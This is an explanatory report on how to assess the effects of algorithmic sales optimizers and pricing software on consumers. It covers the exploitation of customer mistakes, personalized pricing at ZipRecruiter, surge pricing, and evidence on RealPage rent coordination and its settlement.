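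Hidden charges don't always raise sales. Blake and colleagues cite a study of a large German cinema that withheld its surcharge for 3D films until the last step of the purchase. More customers began a purchase, but enough dropped out at checkout that total demand did not change. An assessor therefore can't assume StubHub's 21% holds for another site.

### Correcting beliefs without persuading

When the mistake is about the product, an assessor can ask people what they believe and then give a random half of them the facts. A gym could ask applicants how often they expect to come, then tell half of them how often similar members actually do. Suppose that among people who overestimated their visits, the sign-up rate is 60% without this information and 40% with it. This suggests that a third of their demand rested on the mistake.

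But the message may also persuade people, by making the gym sound like a waste of money or shaming them into staying away. If so, the assessor has replaced the seller's persuasion with another kind and will overestimate the mistake.

A good check is to give the same message to people whose expectations were already correct. They learn nothing new from it, so their choices should not change. If their sign-ups fall from 50% to 45%, the message itself seems to lower sign-ups by about 5 percentage points. Assuming it has the same effect on people who were mistaken, the mistake accounts for about 15 points of their 20-point fall. The assessor can also try several neutral wordings and report the range of results. A second round of questions would show whether people absorbed the facts, since the mistake's effect will look too small if nobody reads the message.

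Comparing customers with experts avoids this problem because it requires no message. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that when all of a person's choices are suspect, an analyst could substitute the choices of similar people who understand the decision. Suppose a brand-name painkiller contains the same drug as a cheaper one, and 60% of ordinary shoppers buy the brand but only 10% of pharmacists do. Up to five-sixths of the brand's sales to ordinary shoppers may then rest on ignorance.

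This assumes that pharmacists are otherwise like their customers. The assessor should compare people with similar incomes and check that the two groups make similar choices where expertise is irrelevant, such as buying bread. Experts are less useful for judging a personalized recommendation. A tailor can tell whether a $90 shirt is well made, but not whether a particular customer will enjoy wearing green.

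A store could also check whether buyers still want what they bought by offering a full refund with free collection a month after the sale, which removes most of the hassle that keeps people from returning things. It would have to make the same offer to buyers in a holdout group, because some people will take a refund on almost anything. If 12% of the optimizer's buyers accept and 7% of the holdout's buyers do, the difference is a sign that the optimizer led to worse purchases.

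A later choice can be misleading too. Someone may return a coat because the weather has changed, or keep a useless gadget to avoid admitting that buying it was a mistake. Asking later works best when the buyer has learned something about the product in the meantime and little else has changed.

### Optimizers that learn which mistakes pay

The subscription and StubHub studies measure mistakes that a fixed design produces in everyone who sees it. An optimizer can also learn which products or messages produce mistakes, and in whom. In a theoretical model by Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025), a platform repeatedly offers one of several products to a user who slowly learns how good each one is. Some products have attributes that make them look better than they are, which the paper calls *glossiness*. The platform can learn which products are glossy from the experience of similar users,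 as Brookings' *A model of behavioral manipulation* explains.

In the model, AI helps users when glossiness wears off quickly and harms them when it lasts. As a simplified example, suppose a platform can charge whatever a product appears to be worth each month. An honest product is worth $10 a month and appears to be, so it earns $120 a year. A glossy one is worth $4 a month but at first appears to be worth $12. If the gloss lasts one month, the glossy product earns $56 in a year, less than the honest one. If the gloss lasts all year, it earns $144, and the user overpays by $96. The glossy product earns more than the honest one once the gloss lasts more than nine months.

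Acemoglu and colleagues also find that a larger number of products lets the platform manipulate users more, by presenting more low-quality, glossy ones. Better data may therefore not help shoppers even when the selection is wide. These results come from a model and are not evidence of what any real platform does, but they suggest a test. An assessor could look for products that sell well to newcomers but badly to people who have tried them, and check whether the optimizer promotes those products more than the previous system did.

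Bar-Gill and colleagues want regulators to use methods that interpret an algorithm's decisions. These methods could reveal, for example, that a system pushes expensive financing to people who rarely compare offers. But an optimizer trained only on sales can exploit customers' mistakes without explicitly measuring them, whether it chooses products or writes deceptive sales text.

A more direct test is to combine a holdout with a correction. The company randomly assigns shoppers to see the optimizer or not, and separately assigns them to a usual page or one that corrects a particular mistake. The results might look like this:

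| Revenue per shopper | Usual page | Page that corrects the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Without the optimizer | $8.00 | $7.50 |
| With the optimizer | $10.00 | $8.25 |
| Gain from the optimizer | $2.00 | $0.75 |

Of the optimizer's $2.00 gain, $1.25 depended on the mistake. Shoppers were already making the mistake before the optimizer was introduced, but it earned the company only 50 cents. If we corrected the mistake without also testing the optimizer, we would find that $1.75 depended on the mistake and wrongly attribute all of it to the optimizer.

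The company should stop the optimizer from learning during the test, or it may find another mistake to profit from. It should also report the results separately for different groups of shoppers, since Bar-Gill and colleagues warn that algorithmic harm can fall disproportionately on women and people of color. The remaining 75 cents could come from better matching, higher prices, or mistakes that the page did not correct.

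## Assessing personalized and real-time pricing

When an optimizer sets prices, extra revenue that does not depend on mistakes can come from creating value, although price extraction is the obvious explanation. *Personalized pricing*, which charges people different prices based on data about them, can bring in buyers who would otherwise have gone without. *Dynamic pricing*, in which prices change with supply and demand but are the same for everyone at a given moment, can get scarce goods to the people who value them most. The effects of both need to be measured, and theory predicts surprisingly little about the results for personalized pricing.

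### What better data can do to surplus

Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, consider a seller with no competitors that gets data sorting its buyers into groups and then charges each group the most profitable price. They prove that, depending on the data, the result can be any split of surplus that meets three conditions:

- consumer surplus is at least zero
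- the seller's profit is at least what the best single price would earn
- the two together do not exceed the surplus available if everyone who values the product above its cost bought it

Buyers can refuse a bad offer, the seller can ignore the data, and the two sides can't share more surplus than there is. These conditions are to be expected, but it is surprising that nothing else limits the outcome.

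In their leading example, equal shares of buyers value a product at $1, $2 and $3, and it costs nothing to supply. With six shoppers, two at each value, a single price of $1 earns $6, $2 earns $8 and $3 earns $6, so the seller charges $2. Profit is $8, or 4/3 of a dollar per shopper. The two shoppers who value the product at $3 gain $1 each, so consumer surplus is $2, or 1/3 of a dollar per shopper. The two who value it at $1 don't buy.

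The table shows what happens when the seller can sort the same six people into groups.

| Groups, by the value of each shopper | Prices | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six together | $2 | $8 | $2 | $10 |
| (1, 1, 2, 3) and (2, 3) | $1 and $2 | $8 | $4 | $12 |
| (1, 1, 2, 3, 3) and (2) | $3 and $2 | $8 | $0 | $8 |
| Each shopper alone | $1, $2 or $3 | $12 | $0 | $12 |

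In the second row, consumer surplus doubles and profit stays the same. The first group contains enough $1 shoppers that selling to all four at $1 earns $4, as much as selling to two of them at $2. In the third row, the first group contains both $3 shoppers, so a price of $3 earns as much as a price of $2. Shoppers then get no surplus, although the seller earns no more than it did without the data. In both cases the seller is indifferent between two prices, but a slight change in the mix of shoppers would make the price in the table more profitable.

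The helpful grouping treats similar people differently, since one $3 shopper pays $1 and the other pays $2. Bergemann and colleagues note in a 2013 working version of the paper that shoppers would therefore have a reason to misreport what they are willing to pay, even to an intermediary trying to help them.

Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, corrects a supporting claim by Bergemann and colleagues that sellers could reach any outcome using groups that each have one definite price. In Kuwahara's counterexample, half the buyers would pay $1 and half $2, and the seller picks between those prices at random. The buyers who get each price are then the same mix, so the original paper's definitions count them as one group, which cannot have two definite prices. Kuwahara offers a new definition that fixes the problem. The original theorem holds with or without this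 change because its proof allows random prices.

An assessor has to know demand to use the theorem. Tekdir (2026), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown*, works out what still holds when demand is unknown. If all we know is that nobody values a product at more than $100 and that it costs nothing to supply, then consumer surplus under a profit-maximizing monopolist is at most about $37 per shopper, with or without personal data. This bound is too loose to settle most disputes.

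The theorem also doesn't imply that every outcome is equally likely. A seller picks its data to raise profit, so it has no reason to seek the outcome in the second row. A marketplace that decides what its sellers can learn about shoppers might seek it, but would need to know a lot about those sellers. *The Limits of Price Discrimination with a Bayesian Seller* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that when only the seller knows its costs, the best outcome for buyers sometimes can't be achieved.

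### Two experiments at ZipRecruiter

The best field evidence on personalized prices comes from ZipRecruiter, an online service that charges employers a monthly fee to find job candidates. Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra describe two experiments there in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*. In the first, which ran for a month from late August 2015, ZipRecruiter showed each of 7,867 prospective customers, mostly small firms, one of ten prices at random, from $19 to $399. About 24% of employers signed up at $99, the standard price, 18% at $199 and 11% at $399. An extra customer costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing to serve, so revenue is a good measure of profit. Doubling the price lost only a quarter of the customers, so ZipRecruiter had been charging far less than the most profitable price.

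Dubé and Misra then fitted a logit model in which the service's appeal to each employer and the employer's sensitivity to price both depended on what it had reported when registering, such as its state, the type of job and the benefits it offered. They coded these answers as 133 yes-or-no variables. To avoid mistaking chance patterns for real ones, they used the LASSO, a method that drops variables that add little to the predictions. They repeated the estimation 100 times with different random weights on the employers to see how uncertain the results were. Finally, they calculated the price that would maximize expected profit from each employer.

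The table gives the model's results per prospective customer, including those who did not sign up.

| Pricing | Share signing up | Revenue | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $99 for everyone | 25% | $25.09 | about $135 |
| $327 for everyone (the best single price) | 12% | $39.01 | $95.22 |
| Personalized, no cap | 12% | $46.57 | $71.41 |
| Personalized, capped at $499 | 13% | $42.21 | $93.28 |

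The $135 figure comes from a rough calculation that applies the limits on consumer surplus from the first checks to each step between the tested prices. From $99 to $159, for example, the price rose by $60 and the sign-up rate fell from 24% to 20%, so the loss was between $12.00 and $14.40 per prospective customer. Adding up the steps to $327 gives a loss of $37 to $44.

Raising the price from $99 to $327 increased profit by 55% and cost customers roughly $40 each, without using any personal data. ZipRecruiter already had this market power but had not been using it. Personalizing the prices raised profit by a further 19% and cost customers another $24. This reduced consumer surplus by 25%, slightly more than the 23% given earlier. Total surplus also fell, by about $16, as we would expect from the output test when prices diverge and sales don't grow.

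With the $499 cap, personalization raised profit by 8% and reduced consumer surplus by only 2%, so total surplus rose by about $1. Nearly all the harm from personalization therefore came from prices above $499, where the evidence is weakest. The highest personalized price was $6,292, but the experiment tested no price above $399. About nine-tenths of the $95 in consumer surplus at the $327 price also comes from willingness to pay above $399, which rests on the logit model's assumptions. The loss of $37 to $44 is more reliable because it uses only prices that ZipRecruiter tried. The capped result is also more realistic, since ZipRecruiter's managers said they were unlikely to consider prices above $499.

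Dubé and Misra checked the predictions in a second experiment in October and November 2015, with about 5,300 new prospective customers. A quarter saw $99, a quarter saw $249, and about half saw a personalized price of up to $499.

| Revenue per prospective customer | $99 | $249 | Personalized, capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | $25.50 | $38.37 | $41.05 |
| Observed | $22.57 | $37.79 | $41.59 |

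The model's predictions for the two new pricing schemes were very close to the actual results, which confirms that it predicts revenue well at prices up to $499. Personalized prices earned 10% more than a flat $249, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.069). Nobody tested the predicted 19% gain without a cap. The estimates of consumer surplus also remain unconfirmed, because an experiment on sales cannot observe surplus directly.

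### Who paid less, and less than what

In the model, 63% of employers got a personalized price below $327. Defenders of personalized pricing can fairly cite this, but ZipRecruiter never charged a flat $327. The lowest personalized price was $126, so every employer would have paid more than the original $99. Soon after the first experiment, ZipRecruiter raised its standard price to $249. The median personalized price was $277, so most employers would have paid more than $249 too.

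The size of the loss also depends on which single price is the baseline. Capped personalized prices reduced consumer surplus by 2% compared with a flat $327, and by 11% compared with the $249 that ZipRecruiter adopted.

Smaller companies and those hiring part-time staff tended to get lower prices, while employers offering more job benefits tended to get higher ones. Personalization therefore shifted costs toward firms that could probably better afford them.

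Dubé and Misra also simulated the prices ZipRecruiter would set if it could use only some of the data. They sorted the variables into six groups, such as location and job benefits, and tested 62 combinations of them. Every combination left customers as a whole worse off than the flat $327 price, and the best one preserved 87% of their surplus. But using all six groups left customers with 1.4% more surplus than using three of them. A rule that bans particular kinds of data could therefore harm customers, even when they would be better off with no personalization.

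These results may not carry over to ordinary shoppers. Employers had a good reason to answer ZipRecruiter's questions honestly, because the company used the answers to find suitable candidates. Shoppers may be more willing to hide information or stop buying in protest. The model also assumes that competitors would not respond.

### Why pricing to scarcity is different

ZipRecruiter can serve another customer without turning anyone away, but on a busy night a ride-hailing company may have to leave one rider waiting to serve another. If 15 people want a ride and there are ten cars, the cars go to whoever asks first when the fare is low, and to those willing to pay most when it is higher. A higher fare may also bring out more drivers. Riders who get a car pay more, so the company extracts some surplus, but the higher fare can also create surplus.

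Castillo and Weyl (2016) show in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase* that higher fares can also let the same drivers serve more people. When fares are too low for the level of demand, few cars are free and the app sends drivers to distant pickups. Suppose each trip takes 15 minutes. A driver whose pickups are five minutes away can complete three trips an hour, but one whose pickups are 25 minutes away can complete only half as many. The long drives leave even fewer cars free and make the next pickups longer still, a cycle that a higher fare can break.

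Castillo (2025), in *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, estimated the overall effect of surge pricing using Uber's data and a model of how riders and drivers respond to fares and how the app matches them across a city. Compared with a uniform fare level chosen by Uber, surge pricing raised rider surplus by 3.57% of gross revenue, or about 36 cents for every $10 in fares. Drivers lost about 10 cents and Uber's current profits fell by 5 cents. Total surplus rose by 2.15% of gross revenue. Riders at all income levels gained, while drivers who worked long hours lost the most, especially women.

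The riders' gain is small compared with the total consumer surplus that the study of Uber's rounded fares attributed to UberX. The size of the gain is also uncertain. In a draft based on Houston data, Castillo (2020) had put it at 6.97% of gross revenue, nearly twice the published figure.

An assessor can often tell personalized pricing from real-time pricing by checking whether two people who request the same trip at the same moment see the same fare. But a price that is the same for everyone may not reflect scarcity. A shop with a full stockroom might double the price of umbrellas whenever it rains. It has enough umbrellas for everyone, so the increase is ordinary price extraction. A fare that responds to scarcity should rise when few cars are free, and the increase should shorten waits or raise the number of completed trips.

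A company can also offer everyone the same menu of prices and waiting times and let them choose. Lyft, for example, gives a discount to riders willing to wait longer. Buchholz, Doval and colleagues (2025) simulated such a menu for Prague taxis in *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time*. Compared with a single price for each trip, the menu raised the platform's profit by 0.9% and left riders slightly better off, without using their personal histories. That profit increase was about two-thirds of what the platform could gain by personalizing prices to each rider's impatience. But personalizing to both impatience and price sensitivity raised profit by about 8%. A menu of waiting times is therefore a good substitute for personalizing to impatience, but that is the least profitable part of personalization, so platforms would still have a strong incentive to use personal data.

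### Drivers' pay

A ride-hailing platform deals with drivers as well as riders, so a study of fares alone can miss a large transfer. In the Prague simulations, drivers' profits fell by 74% when the platform stopped taking their bids and set prices itself. Those profits recovered by more than a tenth when the platform personalized fares, because riders took more trips. According to Microeconomic Insights, these figures assume that no driver would leave the platform, which is reasonable for a small company like Liftago in the short run but not for one that provides most of a driver's income.

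Surge pricing also affects full-time and part-time drivers differently. Christopher Tang, a professor at UCLA, reports in *Does surge pricing really help ride-sharing drivers earn more?* that full-time drivers worked 2% fewer hours under surge pricing and earned 7.8% less a week. Part-time drivers worked 17% more hours and earned 21.3% more. Per hour, full-time drivers therefore earned about 6% less and part-time drivers about 4% more. This fits Castillo's finding that drivers with long hours lose the most.

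Platforms may now be personalizing pay as well. San Francisco Public Press describes tests in which drivers put their phones on a table, opened the Uber app and saw different pay offers for the same ride. Tests with Lyft gave similar results. Critics call this algorithmic wage discrimination and argue that the apps use each driver's history to work out how little that driver will accept. On a February 2024 earnings call, Uber CEO Dara Khosrowshahi spoke of "targeting of different trips to different drivers based on their preferences". That could mean offering drivers trips they like, which would be a matching gain, or offering less to drivers who rarely refuse.

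The phone tests show that pay varies but not why. To find out, researchers would need each driver's record of accepted and refused trips. If drivers who had accepted low offers were later offered less for identical trips, the critics would be right. Researchers would also need the rider's fare for each trip, since a platform can widen its margin by charging riders more, paying drivers less, or both.

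### Discounts, need and inattention

Companies and trade groups defend personalized pricing mainly by arguing that it lets sellers offer discounts to people who would otherwise not buy. The studies above provide some support for this. In Prague, the surplus of riders most sensitive to both price and waiting nearly tripled under personalized fares, compared with a single price. At ZipRecruiter, small employers tended to get the lower prices.

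But a discount only helps if the price is lower than it would otherwise have been. Suppose a shop charges everyone $20, then raises its list price to $30 and sends 60% of its customers a coupon that lowers the price to $22. Most customers now get a discount, but all of them pay more than before. If the shop would have raised its single price to $25 anyway, the coupon saves the customers who received it $3.

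Critics respond that people may be insensitive to price for reasons other than liking the product or having plenty of money. A parent with a sick child and no car will pay a high delivery charge for medicine. Someone who never checks other shops will often overpay. Nothing about training on purchases would make software distinguish these people from enthusiasts. The ZipRecruiter and Prague studies don't resolve this objection because both measure surplus by willingness to pay.

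The two sides therefore disagree partly about facts that a company could measure.

| Measurement | Favors the industry's case | Favors the critics' case |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and average price, compared with the best single price | More people buy and the average price is no higher | Sales are flat and the average price is higher |
| Incomes of the people charged more | Mostly high | Mixed or low |
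| Effect of showing people a rival's lower price | Similar for those charged more and those charged less | Much larger for those charged more |
| Price for the same person when the need is urgent | No change unless supply is short | Higher even when supply is plentiful |

For the first measurement, the company should randomly assign customers to the old price, the best single price or personalized prices. Without the single-price group, it would confuse the effect of personalization with the effect of simply charging more, which was larger at ZipRecruiter. Companies that personalize prices will often have already done most of the work this experiment requires. Random price tests like Instacart's don't personalize prices, but they produce the data a seller needs to start doing so.

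To test for inattention, the company should charge everyone the same price during the test. Otherwise, people charged $30 would have more to gain from a rival's $20 offer than people charged $22, so they would be more likely to leave even if both groups were equally attentive. Suppose the company charges everyone $25 and shows a random half of customers the rival's $20 offer for the same item. The offer cuts purchases from 40% to 36% among people whom the software would normally charge less, and from 40% to 20% among those it would normally charge more. Half the demand in the second group then depends on customers not knowing about a better price, and the software has learned to charge more for that lack of knowledge.

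Outsiders can test whether a seller charges more for urgent need by setting up pairs of test accounts, having one account in each pair search for same-day delivery, and comparing the prices the two are shown for an item in stock. Whether the seller should be allowed to charge more is a question of fairness, because a parent who urgently needs medicine and buys it at the higher price has made no mistake, and the extra charge is a transfer from the parent to the seller.

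Competition could change any of these results. If two shops can each identify the other's customers, both may offer those customers a discount, and prices could fall for everyone willing to switch. An assessor should therefore also track what rivals charge after a seller starts to personalize prices. Disclosure rules would require a notice that a price is personalized, which might help if it prompts people to compare prices. The notice would help least where only one seller exists, or where every seller sets its prices with the same software.

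## Assessing pricing software shared by competitors

When competing sellers adopt the same pricing software and their revenue rises, the software may be helping each seller respond faster to the market, or it may be weakening competition between them. Faster responses tend to raise total surplus, because fewer apartments or hotel rooms stand empty due to outdated prices. Weaker competition moves surplus from buyers to sellers and usually reduces the total.

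The best evidence comes from apartment rents in the United States. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, studied the two dominant programs, RealPage's YieldStar and a competitor's Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage bought in December 2017. These programs recommend a rent for each type of apartment, and managers reportedly accept 80 to 90% of RealPage's recommendations.

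RealPage says that its software estimates how strongly renters respond to a change in rent. If one building raises its rent by $50, some tenants will move next door. If every building nearby does the same, fewer will leave, because the alternatives cost more too. The software will recommend a competitive rent if it optimizes each building separately, but if it optimizes all its users' buildings together, it will recommend what a single landlord who owned them all would charge. RealPage has not published enough detail to show which it does.

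### Why a boom cannot separate the two explanations

Suppose two similar 100-unit buildings each charge $1,500 a month, and only one uses the software. When demand surges, the manager without the software is slow to notice, keeps the rent at $1,500 and fills 98 apartments. The software raises the other building's rent to $1,600, and 95 apartments fill. But landlords acting as a group would also charge more and accept more vacancies. Higher rents and more vacancies among the software's users in a boom could therefore come from either a faster response to demand or coordination between landlords.

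Faster pricing and coordination have different effects in a recession. The slow manager still charges $1,500 and fills only 88 apartments, while software that follows the market cuts the rent to $1,400 and fills 93. Landlords acting as a group would charge at least as much as the slow manager and have more empty apartments. Lower rents and fuller buildings in a recession are good evidence of faster pricing, but they don't rule out coordination, because the same software could do both.

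Another approach compares landlords who use the software where it is common with those who use it where it is rare. If the software only helps each landlord respond faster to the market, renters in a boom can still find cheap apartments with slower landlords. As the software spreads, fewer of these remain, so users' rents and occupancy both rise. In a recession, the first landlords to cut rents attract tenants from slower ones, but this advantage shrinks as others catch up, so users' rents and occupancy both fall. If the software helps landlords coordinate, a larger group of users has fewer outside competitors, so it charges more and accepts more vacancies.

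| | Faster pricing, recession | Faster pricing, boom | Coordination, any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' rents, compared with non-users' | Lower | Higher | Same or higher |
| Users' occupancy, compared with non-users' | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Users' rents as the software spreads | Fall | Rise | Rise |
| Users' occupancy as the software spreads | Falls | Rises | Falls |

### Rents in the recession and the recovery

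To find out who used pricing software from 2005 to 2019, Calder-Wang and Kim searched archived lists of users from an industry conference, the software companies' press releases, and management companies' social media pages. They combined the results with annual rents and occupancy for about 37,000 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas. By 2019, about 25% of the buildings and 34% of the apartments used the software. Their count of 2.42 million apartments is close to the 2.55 million implied by RealPage's disclosures. But the rent data list only each building's manager in 2019, so a building that changed managers may be counted as a user too early. This would tend to make users and non-users look more alike than they were.

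The researchers compared buildings that adopted the software with buildings that never did, in the same metropolitan area and quarter of the rent distribution. In 2009, the worst year of the recession, the software lowered users' rents by 3.8% relative to non-users'. In 2015, during the recovery, it raised them by 2.7% and lowered occupancy by 0.7 percentage points. Users' rents fell further, relative to non-users', in cities where unemployment rose more.

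The rent cut is good evidence of faster pricing, but the evidence on occupancy is weaker. Users' occupancy was 0.4 percentage points higher in 2009, which is not statistically significant. Landlords who adopted the software may also have differed from the rest in ways that affected their rents. To address this, Calder-Wang and Kim used the software's popularity in the other cities where each management company operated as an instrument. This gave a much larger rent cut for 2009, about 16%, but no gain in occupancy. That casts doubt on the larger estimate, because such a large rent cut should have filled more apartments.

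### Neighborhoods where the software is common

The next comparison was between users in different neighborhoods of the same metropolitan area. When the share of apartments in a neighborhood using YieldStar rose by 25 percentage points, rents at YieldStar buildings rose by about 1% and their occupancy fell by about one point. For LRO, rents rose by 1.8% and occupancy fell by 1.4 points. Faster pricing alone would not move rents and occupancy in opposite directions, and a neighborhood's growing popularity should have raised both.

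The spread of YieldStar had no significant effect on LRO users, and the spread of LRO had none on YieldStar users. This suggests that any coordination took place within each program. The evidence is less clear for zip codes, which are larger than the neighborhoods in the main comparison. At that level, the spread of YieldStar had no significant effect on its own users, and as each program spread, occupancy among the other program's users changed, rising for one group and falling for the other.

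Rising costs could produce the same pattern. If insurance became more expensive in the neighborhoods where the software was spreading, landlords would charge more and fill fewer apartments without coordinating. Calder-Wang and Kim think this coincidence is unlikely but cannot rule it out.

### Testing for joint profit maximization

A *conduct test* compares how well competition and joint profit maximization fit observed prices. The analyst uses a demand model to calculate two markups for each building, one for a landlord who maximizes its own profit and one for landlords who maximize their joint profit. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives two estimates of what the apartment costs to supply.

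Suppose two buildings are identical except for their surroundings. Building A has few similar buildings nearby, while B has many, all using the same software.

| | Building A | Building B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rent | $1,510 | $1,500 |
| Markup if each landlord maximizes its own profit | $500 | $450 |
| Cost this implies | $1,010 | $1,050 |
| Markup if users maximize joint profit | $510 | $500 |
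| Cost this implies | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If the landlords were competing, B would have to cost $40 more to supply than A only because it has similar buildings nearby. Joint profit maximization fits better because it implies equal costs. The test assumes that similar buildings nearby affect a landlord's markup but not its costs.

Calder-Wang and Kim estimated demand in ten cities from 2009 to 2019, using a logit model in which tastes differ with income, age and household size. They allowed costs to rise steeply as a building fills up. In their test for 2009 to 2017, a model in which users of the same program, LRO or YieldStar, maximize joint profits fit better than one in which they compete. The test statistics are 2.67 for LRO and 2.93 for YieldStar in the paper's text, but 2.21 and 2.82 in its table. All four exceed 1.96, the usual threshold for significance. The result held when the researchers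 treated all buildings with the same manager as having one owner.

The researchers found no significant evidence of coordination between YieldStar users and LRO users. For 2018 and 2019, after RealPage had bought LRO, they tested users of both programs as one group, and the test could not distinguish full coordination from competition. RealPage has said it kept the two systems separate, which may explain the inconclusive result.

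Shared software can give landlords market power even when each owns only a small share of the market. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, runs from near zero to 10,000 for a monopoly, and US authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Seattle's apartment market scores 61 when apartments are grouped by owner, but 2,796 when they are grouped by pricing software.

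The test only compares two models, and neither has to be exactly right. Models in which landlords gave some weight to other users' profits, but less than to their own, also fit the data better than the competition model. The evidence therefore supports some coordination more strongly than full coordination.

### From $25 a month to a national total

For 2019, joint profit maximization implies a markup $24.90 a month higher than competition does, or about 1.4% of the average rent. Based on RealPage's disclosures, about 4.2 million US apartments use the software, so the total is about $105 million a month, or $1.26 billion a year. The paper's figure is $1.5 billion. Some of those apartments are empty at any time, so renters pay closer to $1.2 billion extra.

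This total assumes that the ten cities represent the whole country and that users of each program coordinated fully. If they coordinated only partly, the total is too high. But it leaves out landlords without the software, who can also charge more when their rivals do.

In slides for an FTC conference, Calder-Wang and Kim highlighted a figure of $53 a month instead. According to the paper, this figure assumes full coordination among all users of both programs after the acquisition. The test did not establish that, so the $25 figure is a better estimate.

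The software's total effect on rents can be larger or smaller than $25, because it also includes the effect of faster pricing. In Seattle in 2009, when few landlords used the software, faster pricing lowered users' rents by more than coordination raised them. By 2019 both effects raised rents. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that from 2016 to 2019 landlords without the software charged markups 29% below the most profitable level. Software can correct this underpricing without coordination, much as price tests did at ZipRecruiter.

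In 2024 the White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that coordination cost renters $70 a month per apartment, or 4% of rent, for a total of $3.8 billion in 2023. That works out to about 4.5 million apartments, so nearly all the difference between this total and Calder-Wang and Kim's comes from the cost per apartment. The Council assumed that landlords coordinated, citing an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study, so its estimate is not independent evidence of coordination.

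The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* explains the method. In the 2024 version of the study, demand at a single building had an elasticity of 4.79, and demand for all apartments together had an elasticity of 1.93. The Council assumed that the elasticity for a group of users falls in a straight line from the first figure to the second as the group's share of apartments grows. Suppose the average rent is $1,750 and 22% of apartments use the same program:

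- elasticity for the group = 4.79 − 0.22 × (4.79 − 1.93) = 4.16
- cost of supply = $1,750 × (1 − 1/4.16) ≈ $1,329
- competitive rent = $1,329 × 4.79/3.79 ≈ $1,680

The difference between $1,750 and $1,680 is the $70.

The gap seems to come mainly from different estimates of where tenants go when their rent rises. The Council's elasticities imply that about 60% of those who leave a building move to another large apartment building. In Calder-Wang and Kim's 2026 model, only 21% do, and the rest move to other kinds of rental housing. If landlords with the same software seldom compete for the same tenants, they gain little by coordinating. Using 21% in the calculation above, and spreading those tenants evenly across buildings, reduces the $70 to about $22.

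This explanation is uncertain. The 2026 elasticities, 3.26 for one building and 1.30 for all buildings, also imply about 60%, which is hard to reconcile with the 21%. Using these elasticities in the Council's formula would give $118. An assessor should therefore check the estimates of where tenants go before relying on either total.

### Full buildings, shared information and gas stations

Doane, Froeb and colleagues, in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, argue that landlords gain little from coordinating rents because most buildings are nearly full. If a rent increase makes ten tenants want to move next door, where only two apartments are empty, the other eight must pay the increase or look farther away. The landlord can therefore raise the rent without the neighbor's cooperation. Average occupancy in the United States was 94.3% in February 2026, and in their simulations coordination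 has a smaller effect when occupancy is high.

This is a good explanation of why the estimated effect is only about 1.4% of rent. It also suggests that the $25 estimate may be too high, because the demand model lets renters choose buildings that may have no vacancies. But even a small percentage of rent is a lot of money across 4.2 million apartments.

Doane and colleagues also argue that better forecasts should lower rents and raise occupancy, because a landlord who is less uncertain about demand has less reason to keep an apartment empty in the hope of a better offer. But during the recovery, users of the software had higher rents and lower occupancy than non-users. Two of the four authors have consulted on cases about algorithmic price-fixing.

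Sharing information can also change rents without coordination. A landlord who learns that nearby buildings are full may raise the rent purely out of self-interest. A conduct test could falsely indicate coordination if its model of competition doesn't account for what landlords know. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate the two. The method works out the full range of costs that could explain the observed rents if landlords set them independently, whatever information they had. If every cost in that range is implausible, better information cannot explain the rents, and something more would be needed, such as landlords punishing rivals who undercut them.

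Gas stations allow a simpler comparison because some have no local competitors. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied German stations and used abrupt changes in pricing patterns to infer which ones had adopted pricing algorithms. Prices rose after adoption where two stations competed, but not where a station had no rival. According to Doane and colleagues, margins rose by roughly 28% when both competing stations adopted. Stations without rivals can also benefit from faster pricing, so it would not by itself explain why only stations with rivals raised their margins. This comparison is rarely possible for apartments, since almost every building has competitors nearby.

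### What a conduct test cannot show

A conduct test can show that rents resemble those a single owner would choose, but not that anyone agreed to charge them. In their slides, Calder-Wang and Kim describe their results as "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing".

Pricing software shared by competing landlords could raise rents above competitive levels because a programmer set it to maximize their joint profit, or because it learned to avoid competition. A statistical error could have the same effect. Suppose the software raises rents at ten neighboring buildings in the same week and few tenants leave. If it doesn't account for the alternatives also becoming more expensive, it will greatly underestimate how much renters respond to price and recommend further increases. The landlords would then charge more than they would if they were competing, although nobody intended it.

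We also can't tell from the software company's incentives whether it would recommend competitive or coordinated prices. The economist Joseph Harrington argues that a software company should recommend competitive prices, because higher ones could put off new customers. Calder-Wang and Kim reply that coordinated prices, which rise as more landlords join, could help the company keep its existing customers.

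A positive conduct test is a good reason for a regulator to subpoena the code and check whether it uses demand at one building or across all users. The test does not model how prices change over time, so it suits long leases better than airline seats or hotel rooms, whose prices depend on how much time is left to sell them.

### How the RealPage cases ended

The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords to the suit in January 2025. It alleged that the landlords had unlawfully shared private data and agreed to use RealPage's software to align their rents. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage's YieldStar program and its successor also had "guardrails", rules that could override the model and tended to push rents up.

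RealPage settled in November 2025. With narrow exceptions, its software can no longer use competitors' nonpublic data to recommend a rent. It can train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and not from active leases. If the software limits rent cuts, it must limit increases equally. A monitor will oversee compliance for three years. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) states that there was no trial, no ruling on the facts or the law, and no admission. The court had entered the judgment by July 2026, according to a department filing.

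That month the landlord Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 apartments, also agreed to settle. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) gives the terms. Some state claims continue. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement had made their case moot.

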